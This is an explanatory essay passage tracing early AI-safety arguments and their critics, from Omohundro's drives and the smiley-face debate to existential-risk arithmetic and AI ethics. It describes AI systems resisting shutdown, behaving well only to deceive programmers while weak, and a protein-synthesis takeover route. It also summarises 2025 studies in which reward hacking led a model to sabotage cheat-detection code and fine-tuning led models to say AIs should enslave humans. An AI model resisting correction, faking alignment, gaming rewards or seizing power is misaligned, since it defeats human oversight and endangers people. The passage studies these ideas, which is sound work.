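The idea goes back at least to the eighteenth century, when David Hume argued that reason alone cannot set our ends. But the transhumanists had a particular reason to take strange minds seriously, having spent years discussing uploads, aliens and posthuman gods. Yudkowsky described a map of all possible minds on which humanity is a tiny dot, and thought that two AIs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. He argued that people often mistakenly assume other minds share human desires. His example was the covers of old science-fiction magazines, where artists drew bug-eyed monsters carrying off women in torn dresses without asking why a giant insect would find a woman attractive.

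### Why a chess program might resist you

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that even a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips or play chess is dangerous. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he described tendencies that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI of any design "unless explicitly counteracted". They include improving itself, protecting its goals from modification, protecting itself from harm, and acquiring resources and using them efficiently.

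The reasoning is short, and Omohundro (2016) later stated each drive in a line in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*. If your goal is to play good chess, and more resources help you play better chess, you should try to get more resources. If changing the goal would mean less chess, you should resist the change. Suppose a robot expects to play ten games a day for a year. It will play 3,650 games if left alone and none if its owner switches it off tonight. Its goal gives no weight to what the owner wants, so it has a reason to resist being switched off. Omohundro complained that hundreds of vitriolic forum posts had disputed this simple point.

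Making the AI value obeying the off switch is an obvious remedy but a difficult one. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) describes a later analysis by Nate Soares and colleagues of why. An AI that values shutdown too little will resist it, while one that values it too much will try to make people press the button. If the designers make the AI indifferent to shutdown, it may take wild risks, because it can have itself shut down if they go badly.

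There are exceptions to the drives. An AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible won't hoard them, as LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* points out. There is a more serious doubt about how Omohundro expected self-improving systems to behave. He thought they would turn their goals into a utility function, a formula that scores every possible outcome, and then choose whatever scores highest. Burden observes that humans, the most generally intelligent creatures we know of, don't obviously do this, and thinks it unclear whether a superintelligence would.

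Good had anticipated the point about the off switch, and Thomas Ryan's 1977 novel *The Adolescence of P1* has a program that seeks resources and fakes its own death to avoid destruction. Omohundro's contribution was to derive such behaviour from the economics of rational choice. He didn't need any transhumanist premises, although transhumanists gave him an audience. Ben Goertzel, the extropians' chronicler, co-edited the conference volume that included his paper.

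### The smiling faces

The fourth premise is that people will get the goal wrong. Yudkowsky's chapter describes two ways this could happen. In what he called a philosophical failure, someone might build an AI to impose communism or libertarianism and discover too late that the political system doesn't make people happy. In a technical failure, the goal is fine but the code does something else. His example of this came from Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin.

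In 2001 Hibbard proposed building machines whose deepest emotion was love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that the new machines were rewarded when people were happy and punished when they were unhappy. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence built this way would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

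In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky's example made contradictory assumptions, since the AI was intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human one. He added that face-recognition systems were already good at identifying people in surveillance video, and that he had never proposed the type of neural network Yudkowsky criticised.

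Yudkowsky replied on SL4 in June 2006, with copies to the extropian and World Transhumanist Association lists. He said that an AI doesn't get to review its code and reject it if it seems wrong: "The AI *is* the code." A superintelligence might understand perfectly well what Hibbard had meant and still act on the code he had built.

Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), worked through the example with imaginary training data. The programmers show the AI three smiles, which they mark as positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, which they mark as negative. At least two rules fit all of these examples:

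| What the AI sees | When | "A smiling person" | "A smile shape" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos of smiling people | Training | Yes | Yes |
| Frowns, cats, a boat, a car | Training | No | No |
| A new photo of a smiling person | Later | Yes | Yes |
| A molecular smiley face | Later | No | Yes |

The rules differ only on the last row, and the AI encounters that case only after it can manufacture molecules. More photographs help, but no training set can rule out every wrong way to sort images into smiles and everything else. A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to sort them. The learner's built-in biases determine which it picks from those that training doesn't rule out, and those biases may not match what the programmer intended.

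He illustrated the danger with a story about the US Army that may be a legend, and whose source he could not trace. In the story, researchers trained a network on half of their 200 photographs to spot camouflaged tanks, and it classified the other half perfectly. It failed in the Pentagon's tests because all the photographs of tanks were from cloudy days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather instead.

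Even if Hibbard solved this problem and the machine recognised human smiles exactly as people do, Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be no better, because a superintelligence could wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start making copies. In 2004 Hibbard had revised the proposal so that human agreement would keep correcting the machine's definition of happiness. Yudkowsky expected that version to mass-produce things resembling programmers who say yes.

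In each case the AI looks safe at first. While it is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it pleases them. A commenter on the post suspected that such an AI would behave well mainly to deceive its programmers, since the few smiles it could get early on would be trivial compared with the number it could make later.

Hibbard was right that a superintelligence could tell the two kinds of face apart, but he had no good answer to the objection that this wouldn't make it care about the difference. Yudkowsky assumed a particular design, in which the machine's idea of a smile would stay fixed while everything else about it improved. Hibbard also thought that the main difficulty was political, a criticism that concerns who would control AI.

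Wiener had already described the basic error, and in Jack Williamson's 1947 story *With Folded Hands*, robots obey an order to protect people so thoroughly that they lobotomise anyone who resists. The molecular technology and galactic scale in the smiles example come from transhumanism. Without nanotechnology, a machine with the goal of producing more smiles might put something in the water supply. That would be horrible, but people would have some chance of stopping it.

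### The first one wins

Nanotechnology mattered even more to the last premise. Critics often asked how a program confined to a computer could hurt anyone. Bostrom listed what a superintelligence would probably invent, starting from Drexler's molecular manufacturing: very powerful computers, weapons that could safely disarm a nuclear power, self-copying space probes, an end to ageing, uploading, and the revival of frozen cryonics patients. Apart from the weapons, these were more or less the technologies extropians hoped for. He thought the first superintelligence might well have no rival and could thwart any attempt to interfere with it.

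Yudkowsky's chapter imagines one way an AI could gain power over the physical world. The AI works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make them to order, and persuades or pays somebody to mix the products. These form a crude molecular machine, which builds better ones. Yudkowsky guessed that this might take about a week, and said that a smarter mind would probably find a faster way. The AI could then rearrange the solar system without armies or blackmail. He wrote that it "does not hate you, nor does it love you", but that it can use your atoms for something else.

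In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved one step of this scenario, the prediction of protein structures, but no molecular factories followed. This is modest evidence against the one-week timetable, but AlphaFold was not an agent pursuing its own goals, and designing machines out of new proteins requires much more than predicting the shapes of natural ones.

The idea that one AI might end up ruling the world also predates the early safety community. In 1966 the writer C. M. Cade argued that whichever nation built a superhuman machine would dominate the others, but Cade thought building it would take "a major national effort". The early safety community believed a small private team could do it, which meant that such a team might also save everyone. Yudkowsky pointed out that raising a hundred million dollars is hard, but much easier than changing the politics of the whole world.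 If the first superintelligence decides everything, researchers have to get Friendly AI right only once, but they have to do it on the first try and before anyone less careful succeeds.

Together, the premises explain the ranking better than any one of them does separately. On these premises, an unfriendly superintelligence would make every other problem irrelevant, and a friendly one could solve most of them. Yudkowsky had argued in the 1990s for getting superintelligence before nanotechnology. Bostrom made the same case and concluded that people should build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". Many members also valued the far future highly, which raised the stakes further.

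Misuse could look secondary because anyone trying to misuse a superintelligence would also face Hibbard's problem. Bostrom did list a superintelligence that serves only its creators as a risk, but a tyrant who asked for eternal glory might get something he didn't intend.

### Hanson's objection

The sharpest early attack on this picture came from another extropian, Robin Hanson. In November 2008 he began arguing with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias* about whether an AI could improve itself so fast that it left everyone else behind. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts; "foom" is their word for the sudden jump.

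Hanson asked readers to imagine that they were venture capitalists, and that a company called UberTool had found a set of tools that help improve one another. The company planned to keep nearly all the improvements secret until its costs were so low that it could suddenly take over most industries. Hanson asked readers what it would take to make them believe this.

Hanson thought Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying it. In 1962 Engelbart saw that computers could help people build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to an audience in San Francisco. Despite this head start, Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed without having displaced much. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have changed this, because most tools also need thousands of small improvements, which usually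 come from a large community of builders and users.

He then listed what determines how far the best competitor gets ahead. A few big design choices widen the gap. Leaks and common standards narrow it, and so does competitors' reliance on one another for inputs, because the winner's suppliers also gain. He thought the gains from farming and industry spread fairly widely mainly because information leaked. If AI progresses the same way, no single project wins, and any one project's goals matter much less. Hanson advised anyone worried about a single winner to encourage whatever keeps competitors close together, whereas a secretive project racing to be first widens the gap.

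Yudkowsky accepted the list but thought Hanson had chosen the wrong precedents. He preferred the origin of life and the human brain, both of which did take over the world. He added "recursivity" to Hanson's factors, meaning the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought this explained why human brains won and Engelbart didn't. Engelbart's team made better tools, but the people using them still had the same brains, whereas an AI that improves itself produces a better designer. He also noted that an AI might seize poorly defended computers across the internet and then defend them against its rivals.

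Neither Hanson nor Yudkowsky had much data. Hanson counted three bursts of growth in all of human history, and Yudkowsky relied on two events, neither of which involved engineers. The years since have looked more like Hanson's account in one respect, because several companies train models of similar ability and quickly learn from each other. But AI now writes much of the code at the companies that build it, so the feedback loop that Engelbart lacked has begun, though it still includes people. It is too early to say who was right about where that loop leads. Disaster also may not require a single winner, since the AI researcher Paul Christiano later described more gradual ways of losing control.

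Both men were transhumanists, so that was not the source of their disagreement. The first post in the book's postscript is Hanson's "We Agree: Get Froze", about having your body frozen when you die.

### Do the premises fit today's models?

A modern language model is a neural network that learns to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing. Its makers then train it by rewarding it for giving answers they like and for completing tasks, but nobody writes down its goals.

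Yudkowsky describes this surprisingly well in his chapter. He worried that researchers would pile up working algorithms without any deep understanding of how the whole system worked, and would assume that the result was friendly. He was less far-sighted about the method. He thought early hopes that layered neural networks would turn out intelligent were like alchemy, but such networks now underlie all the leading models.

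The fourth premise has changed the most. Any current chatbot can explain why a molecular smiley face is not a happy person, so Hibbard's confidence that an AI could tell the two apart looks justified. But reward hacking, which means collecting the reward without doing the task, suggests that models often don't act on what they understand. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real tasks where the cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

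In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security holes. The model then gave malicious answers about a fifth of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, and sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans. This is decent evidence for the orthogonality thesis, since a small amount of training made a capable model much nastier without making it stupid.

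But neither model behaved like a paperclip maximiser. When the users in Betley's training data asked for insecure code for a computer-security class, the model did not become malicious. When MacDiarmid's team told their model during training that cheating was acceptable, it went on cheating, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared. The reason for a request would have made no difference to a machine that pursued only smile shapes. These models seem to pick up a whole character from what their training implies about them, using human ideas of good and bad behaviour. That offers some hope of training a good character, but it also means that a careless reward can cause misbehaviour far beyond the task it was for.

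The third premise is harder to judge. Language models have no explicit utility function to protect, so Omohundro's argument applies to them only to the extent that training makes them pursue goals persistently. Companies have a reason to train for that persistence, because they want agents that keep working on a task for days and find ways around obstacles.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares restated the case for worrying about a superintelligence with the wrong goals. They now expect those goals to come from training rather than from a programmer who writes the wrong one. Training selects for useful behaviour, but they argue that it also leaves an AI with preferences nobody chose. They compare this to evolution, which rewarded our ancestors for eating energy-rich food but produced people who enjoy sweeteners with almost no energy. While the AI is weak,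 its preferences lead it to behave much as its makers want. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that once it has better options, it will stop doing so and everyone will die.

How far they diverge is the main disagreement among people who accept the rest of the argument. The 2025 experiments can't settle it, because they used models that researchers could still catch and retrain, and Yudkowsky never expected Hibbard's machine to start copying faces at that stage.

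## Why did harms short of extinction rank so low?

Much of the reason the early safety community paid so little attention to smaller harms is a rule for comparing dangers that Bostrom set out in 2002 and 2003. Under that rule, almost any harm that humanity can recover from counts for little. The case for worrying about wrong goals doesn't explain this by itself, because people can fear a hostile superintelligence and still care about police cameras.

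### Which disasters count

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted dangers by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A stolen car is personal and "endurable", a genocide is local and "terminal", and the thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. He kept the term "existential risk" for dangers that are both global and terminal, meaning they would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

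Most of what people call catastrophes fail this test because humanity could recover from them. Bostrom wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting ten years would be horrible, but that humanity could eventually recover. He acknowledged that the world wars and the Black Death were tragic for the people they struck, but for the species as a whole he called them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". By this standard, the harm from a biased hiring program ranks far lower still.

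The definition also covers more than extinction. Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes:

- Bangs are sudden extinctions, whether by accident or on purpose.
- Crunches leave people alive but permanently unable to become posthuman, for example because they have used up the resources that an advanced civilisation needs.
- Shrieks produce a posthuman world that is only a sliver of what it could have been, such as one that reflects the wishes of a single uploaded mind.
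- Whimpers are slow. A posthuman civilisation arises and gradually loses everything people value.

The transhumanist influence is clearest in the category of crunches. Because humanity's "potential" includes becoming posthuman, a world where people lived contentedly forever with the technology of 2002 would count as an existential disaster. Someone who doesn't hope for a posthuman future has no reason to group that world with extinction.

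But the classification did not single out AI. Bostrom ranked the bangs roughly by probability and put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, followed by nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation we might be living in. A badly programmed superintelligence came fourth. He offered the order only as a basis for discussion, but it suggests that his rule gave low priority to small harms rather than to misuse in general.

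Bostrom thought it would be misguided to put the total chance of existential disaster below 25%. He proposed a rule of thumb, maxipok: "Maximize the probability of an okay outcome", where any outcome without an existential disaster is okay. He contrasted serious work on preventing such disasters with "feel-good projects". Taken literally, maxipok gives no reason to prefer a just world to an unjust one if both avoid disaster, though Bostrom did not take it that literally and said that other moral aims exist.

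Judging a technology by its effect on existential risk can lead to a very different assessment of it. The paper lists surveillance among the technologies worth developing vigorously, because it could help enforce rules against weapons that might kill everyone. It also mentions that surveillance could keep a bad world government in power forever, but it doesn't discuss the more ordinary question of whom the police will watch.

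### The arithmetic of *Astronomical Waste*

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) explained why the stakes were so lopsided. An advanced civilisation could support people with the energy that stars now radiate into empty space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. Bostrom estimated that machines built around one star could perform 10^42 operations per second and that simulating a human brain takes about 10^17. At those rates, the supercluster could support 10^38 simulated people at a time. If each lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster loses 10^38 possible lives, or about 10^29 per second.

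Nick Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" also gives a lower figure for readers who doubt that a computer could house a person. With ten billion biological people around each star, the total is 10^23, and each second of delay in settling space loses more than ten trillion possible lives.

Bostrom took this as a reason to put safety ahead of speed, whereas Billy Brown had used a similar argument on the extropians' list to favor hurrying, counting the deaths that each year of delay would cause. Suppose that settled space would support the same number of people every year for a billion years. Delaying settlement by 10 million years would lose 1% of those lives, and cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save the same number on average. Galaxies last for billions of years, so Bostrom wrote that a one-point cut was worth a delay of "over 10 million years". He told utilitarians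 that reducing existential risk should be their first, second, third and fourth priority.

The same arithmetic makes present-day harms seem negligible. On the lower estimate, a billion years of settled space would contain about 10^30 lives. Cutting the chance of extinction by one part in a billion billion would then save a trillion lives in expectation, several times the number of people ever born. By this measure, no campaign against discrimination or police surveillance could matter as much unless it also changed the odds of extinction.

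### What happens without the assumptions

The calculation assumes total utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome has the most total well-being, so creating a happy person counts as much as saving one. It also assumes that people will settle space and may live as digital minds, and that a life in the distant future matters as much as one today. The last idea became central to longtermism, which some critics regard as transhumanism under a new name.

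The table extends Bostrom's figures by removing three of these assumptions in turn, with each row keeping the changes above it. The figures are based on a civilisation that lasts a billion years and lives that each last a century.

| Assumption | Future lives at stake | Value of cutting extinction risk by one point |
|---|---|---|
| Digital minds throughout the supercluster | 10^45 | 10^43 lives |
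| Only biological people | 10^30 | 10^28 lives |
| Ten billion people who never leave Earth | 10^17 | 10^15 lives |
| Future lives count for 1% less each year | 10^10 | 100 million lives |

Digital minds make very little difference to the argument. Without them, the numbers are smaller but still enormous, and the trade-off between risk and delay stays the same because both sides shrink by the same factor.

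Dropping the assumption that humanity will settle space makes more difference. Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point is still worth far more than anything an ordinary charity could achieve, but cutting it by one part in a billion billion is worth a tenth of a life instead of a trillion lives. People who expect humanity to stay on Earth can still put extinction first, but they need some evidence that their work reduces the risk by a noticeable amount.

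Discounting can overturn the ranking. Malaria kills roughly 600,000 people a year, so a century without it would save about 60 million lives, not far from the 100 million in the last row. Including space settlement in the calculation would hardly change the comparison, because at 1% a year a life ten thousand years from now counts for about 10^-43 of a life today. Bostrom said his conclusion could survive some discounting, but it does so only if the rate is extremely low or falls over time. But a steady 1% rate also implies that one death today is worse than the deaths of trillions of people in ten thousand years. Few philosophers accept that, and Bostrom had good grounds for resisting it.

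The remaining assumption is total utilitarianism. Bostrom also considered a "person-affecting" view, which holds that our duties are mainly to people who exist now or will exist whatever we do. On this view, extinction is terrible because it kills people, and the loss of possible future people does not make it worse. Each of the six billion or so people then alive would lose about 40 years of life. Bostrom put that loss in the same "big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease, and said that existential risk would then be very important but not completely dominant.

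Bostrom then added the transhumanist hope that people now living will survive to enjoy the settled universe, perhaps for billions of subjective years. If there is even a 1% chance of this, each of them stands to lose an expected ten million years or more of life, instead of 40. Extinction is again by far the worst thing that could happen to them, but they also need the technology to arrive before they die. Bostrom concluded that people who hold this view must balance safety against speed.

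Transhumanism was only one reason for this ranking, since a total utilitarian who expects humanity to last a long time can reach it without any interest in uploading or ending ageing. But for people who care mainly about those already alive, transhumanist expectations make extinction the only problem that matters much, rather than one terrible problem among several.

### A machine that cures poverty

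The Singularity Institute also had a shorter argument that didn't depend on calculations about the far future. According to the anonymous blog post *Yudkowsky* (2005), the institute thought reliably altruistic AI offered better prospects for dealing with disease, poverty and hunger. The post is a weak source, but its claim fits what others in the community wrote. Bostrom, for example, thought early superintelligence was desirable partly because it could advise on policy and speed up defences against nanotechnology.

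About 150,000 people die every day. If a friendly superintelligence would end disease and ageing, bringing it forward by a single day would save most of them, and a charity that treats one disease in one country would seem to achieve little by comparison. People who reasoned this way could still consider poverty important, but they expected superintelligence to solve it.

The argument works only if the superintelligence arrives fairly soon, turns out friendly, and does so partly because of the donor's money. Astronomical stakes are little help in choosing a charity if nobody can tell whether the charity affects them. In an exchange with the institute held by Open Philanthropy (2011), a correspondent from the charity evaluator GiveWell agreed that a friendly AI would be "astronomically beneficial" if it came before an unfriendly one, but suspected that the institute's work would not help bring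 that about. The correspondent was still deciding whether to tell the institute's existing donors to keep giving or to stop.

### Carrico's objection

Dale Carrico, a lecturer in rhetoric at Berkeley, thought this way of talking about technology was bad for democracy. He argued this as a fellow of one of the movement's own think tanks, the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), which Bostrom and James Hughes had founded in 2004.

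Carrico (2007), in *A Superlative Schema of Critiques of Transcendentalized Technology*, argued that transhumanists inflated ordinary political goods into godlike powers. Talk of superintelligence depends on reliable knowledge, talk of endless life on healthcare that people freely choose, and talk of limitless wealth on a fair sharing of common resources. People have to argue and organise to get any of these goods, and Carrico thought the politics disappears if they expect a technology to deliver the perfect version. He saw nothing to gain from giving up "the urgencies of today for an idealized and foreclosed future".

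In a blog post four days later, *Why Pay Attention to Marginal Techno Discourses?* (2007), Carrico complained of "technofixes over engagement with structural social problems", giving overconsumption and militarism as examples. He thought extropians mattered mostly as a symptom, because they openly expressed beliefs that business leaders and policymakers held in a milder form. He did not claim that extropians themselves had much power.

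Giulio Prisco, a transhumanist, replied in an essay, *In Defense of Superlativity*, which IEET quotes at length alongside Carrico's response. Prisco argued that science can in principle understand bodies and minds completely, and that a person is the information in their brain, so nothing supernatural prevents uploading. He expected uploading late in this century or in the next, too late for himself, and had signed up for cryonics. He wrote that the future "will be what we make of it" and that the chance of seeing it gave him energy.

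Carrico answered that Prisco had ignored all five of his charges, which included encouraging elitism and distorting public debate. He was largely right, because Prisco defended the possibility of uploading, while Carrico's main complaint was political. But the complaint also relied on the belief that superintelligence was a silly fantasy, which has held up much worse than his politics. If there is a real chance that a machine will kill everyone, preventing it is urgent now. Carrico also gave no evidence that transhumanists had drawn resources away from anything else, and in 2007 there were too few of them to take much money or attention from healthcare.

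### AI ethics becomes a separate field

Other researchers studied the harms that the early safety community had ranked low, mostly without reference to transhumanism. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph. The worst program was wrong about roughly a third of darker-skinned women but fewer than 1% of lighter-skinned men. The next year Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used a patient's predicted medical costs to estimate how ill the patient was. Hospitals had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program passed over many Black patients.

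This resembles the error in Yudkowsky's argument with Hibbard, where a machine pursues smiles instead of happiness. But *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) points out that the two fields tend to explain such errors differently. Safety researchers usually say that the designers specified the wrong objective. Ethics researchers say that the system has absorbed an old injustice and spread it, and they ask whose interests the objective served. They draw on social theory and on the study of science and technology as social activities, and often recommend regulation, outside audits or giving the people affected a say in the design. Their field also covers surveillance, jobs lost to automation and the treatment of the workers who prepare training data.

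Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, suggests two reasons for the split between work on existential risk and work on AI ethics. The first is that existential risk research has concentrated on AI agents that pursue goals, while ethics research covers many kinds of system. The second is that leading voices on existential risk often subscribe to longtermism or effective altruism, which some ethics researchers find irrelevant or objectionable. Effective altruist donors later paid for much of the safety research. By 2023, people well outside transhumanism were also ranking extinction above other harms. Kasirzadeh cites a CNN interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, said that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

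Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how far apart AI safety and AI ethics are as fields. They collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and then a language model to pick out those on safety or ethics. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. About 45% of the papers used only safety keywords, 46% used only ethics keywords and under 10% used both. They then mapped who had written papers with whom, leaving out anyone with a single paper, and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field.

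That figure is hard to reconcile with another of their results, that 51% of the authors on the map were "mixed". An author needed only a few keywords from the other field to count as mixed, so this result is weak evidence that authors worked in both fields, but it suggests the fields are less separate than the headline figure implies.

They also report that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps, and conclude that the connection is fragile. But when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the effect comes from a few prolific people connecting the whole network. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of safety and ethics authors could reach each other within five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% under random labels. That gap is real but not enormous, and because the data begin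 in 2020, they can't show whether transhumanist priorities caused it.

### Who gets to call their work safety?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) defend the "Safety Conception", which counts research as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Under this definition, work on bias, privacy and lost income would belong to the field as much as work on superintelligence.

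Many safety researchers would agree with that definition, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that the field often behaves as if it held a narrower one. MIRI said safety research was needed because an AI's incentives might "catastrophically conflict" with what people want. The Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, said it existed foremost because misaligned AI might be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. Wikipedia's article opens with a broad definition, followed by a statement that the field is particularly concerned with existential risk.

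The boundary of AI safety affects who works with whom, which projects get funding and which experts governments consult about "safety", a word Britain dropped from its AI institute's name in 2025. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want researchers to judge every effort to reduce harm on its merits. They admit that some important questions would still fall outside AI safety, such as whether a company has any right to the power it holds, because that question is not only about harm.

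A wider definition of AI safety would probably bring more ethics researchers into the discussion, but it would not settle which risks should come first. Someone persuaded by *Astronomical Waste* also believes in judging projects on their merits, and has a calculation that ranks preventing extinction highest.

### Does talk of extinction distract people?

Critics made a simpler version of Carrico's complaint after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when politicians began to discuss whether AI might kill everyone. In a 2023 editorial, Nature told its readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes that editorial. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee also thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract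 policymakers from cyber attacks, child abuse material and disinformation, though it did not rule out a catastrophe.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge with three survey experiments in 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. One group read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity, another read five about its immediate harms, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items were real headlines that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the New York Times so that only the content would differ. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

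The stories about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second study, the perceived impact of those harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed statistical significance after correcting for the number of tests. The larger third study found no such fall. In every group, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

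This is good evidence against the idea that a few frightening headlines make readers forget about bias or lost jobs. It is much weaker evidence about the distraction critics mostly have in mind, which concerns grants, research careers and laws. The experiments measured only opinion, shortly after people had read the headlines. Participants could rate both dangers as serious, but a foundation has to divide a limited budget, and a parliament has limited time to debate bills. Hoes put the result more cautiously than the paper's title does, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not come "automatically" at the expense of present problems.

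Warnings about extinction may not even win much support for preventing it. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and argues that extinction warnings have not produced lasting public pressure, whereas concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. The researchers work for advocacy and communications groups that want people to act, so they have a practical reason to care which message works. If they are right, campaigners who fear superintelligence should probably talk more about near-term harms.

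### Nobody else was doing it

The early community could also defend its priorities without any astronomical numbers, because one more researcher usually makes a bigger difference to a problem that ten people study than to one that ten thousand study. Bostrom complained in 2002 that scholars had written more about the habits of dung flies than about existential risks, and the Singularity Institute later described itself as the only organisation dedicated to reducing catastrophic risks from AI. By contrast, many people already worked on poverty, discrimination and civil liberties.

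This argument is a strong defence of what a few dozen people did around 2002. Although it supports a division of labour, it doesn't justify calling other people's causes "feel-good projects". It is also weaker for near-term AI harms than for poverty, since few people were studying biased algorithms then either.

The argument for putting extinction first because few people work on it weakens as more people join. In Roytburg and Miller's data, safety papers were almost as common as ethics papers between 2020 and 2025. Their safety category includes plenty of work on ordinary reliability, and they chose which conferences to count, so this doesn't show that equal numbers of people now study extinction and discrimination. But anyone who still makes the argument has to check that extinction risk is still neglected.

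### Small harms that add up

Kasirzadeh disputes the assumption, usually shared by both sides of this argument, that existential risks and everyday harms are different things. She calls the familiar picture of existential risk "decisive" because a superintelligence or some other very powerful system causes the catastrophe in one abrupt event. In her "accumulative" alternative, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until something it would once have survived causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

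Suppose fake videos have left voters unwilling to believe anything they see, automation has put millions out of work, and automated hacking has made banks and hospitals unreliable. Each problem makes the others harder to fix, because a government that nobody trusts will struggle to raise taxes to support the unemployed or to convince people which banks are safe. A long power cut that the country would have got through ten years earlier might then start a chain of failures that nobody can stop.

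If smaller harms can slowly add up to an existential catastrophe, Bostrom's definition requires people to take that possibility seriously, because it depends on the outcome, not the speed. His classification left some room for slow disasters in the categories he called "crunches" and "whimpers". But he thought crunches were much less likely than "bangs", his term for sudden extinction disasters, and advised against letting crunches dominate people's thinking.

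The difficult step in arguing for an accumulative catastrophe is showing that serious damage would be permanent. Europe recovered from the Black Death and two world wars, so the argument needs some reason why people would never rebuild this time. Kasirzadeh's answer is that societies now depend on so many connected systems that failures can spread and reinforce one another. That makes a collapse easier to imagine, but it doesn't show that it would be permanent. She also leaves open where the critical thresholds lie, so nobody can yet say how much a particular harm adds to the risk.

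Her argument gives people who care only about existential risk a reason to work on disinformation and mass unemployment. It gives them less reason to help the patients whom the hospital program passed over, because on this view the injustice to those patients matters only to the extent that it contributes to a general collapse.

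## Why did they worry less about who would control AI?

The early safety community discussed who would control a superintelligence, and usually concluded that no human should. Members who distrusted governments did not trust companies, rival researchers or one another with that much power either. They hoped to build a machine that treated everyone fairly, and then to give up control of it. Whether that worked would depend on how well they built the machine, so they treated the politics of who owned it as a secondary problem, and sometimes as a distraction.

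### The Sysop

The idea first appeared in Yudkowsky's long argument with den Otter, who wanted to become a superintelligence personally, arguing that nobody could trust one that belonged to someone else. In *Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky (2000) proposed building a "Sysop Mind" instead. Named after the system operator who runs a shared computer, it would be an AI that let people upload their minds and become far more intelligent, but stopped them from harming each other. It would have to stay more intelligent than anyone it supervised. It would probably also control their access to the physical world, so an uploaded den Otter could move matter only by asking the Sysop. Yudkowsky doubted this would feel restrictive, because the Sysop would carry out any request that did not conflict with its own goals.

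Another member, who posted as sayke, called this a theocracy and doubted that monkeys, meaning humans, would find it stable. Yudkowsky replied that the Sysop, luckily, would not be a monkey. He argued that if a thousand people became superintelligent and fought, each would have a 0.1% chance of winning, whereas a trusted Sysop might have a 30% chance of working, so even a completely selfish person should prefer the Sysop. Yudkowsky answered "I don't trust you" when sayke asked about keeping the peace personally.

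In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) explained why he expected a single governing superintelligence, which he called a Sysop, rather than many independent AIs. If every new superintelligence founded its own society, most might be good, but he compared adding more of them to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. For example, if one in fifty is an aggressor, the chance that a hundred include none is 0.98^100, or about 13%. Perfect defences would stop an aggressor from conquering its neighbours, but they would also stop anyone from rescuing the trillions of minds a ruler might create and torture.

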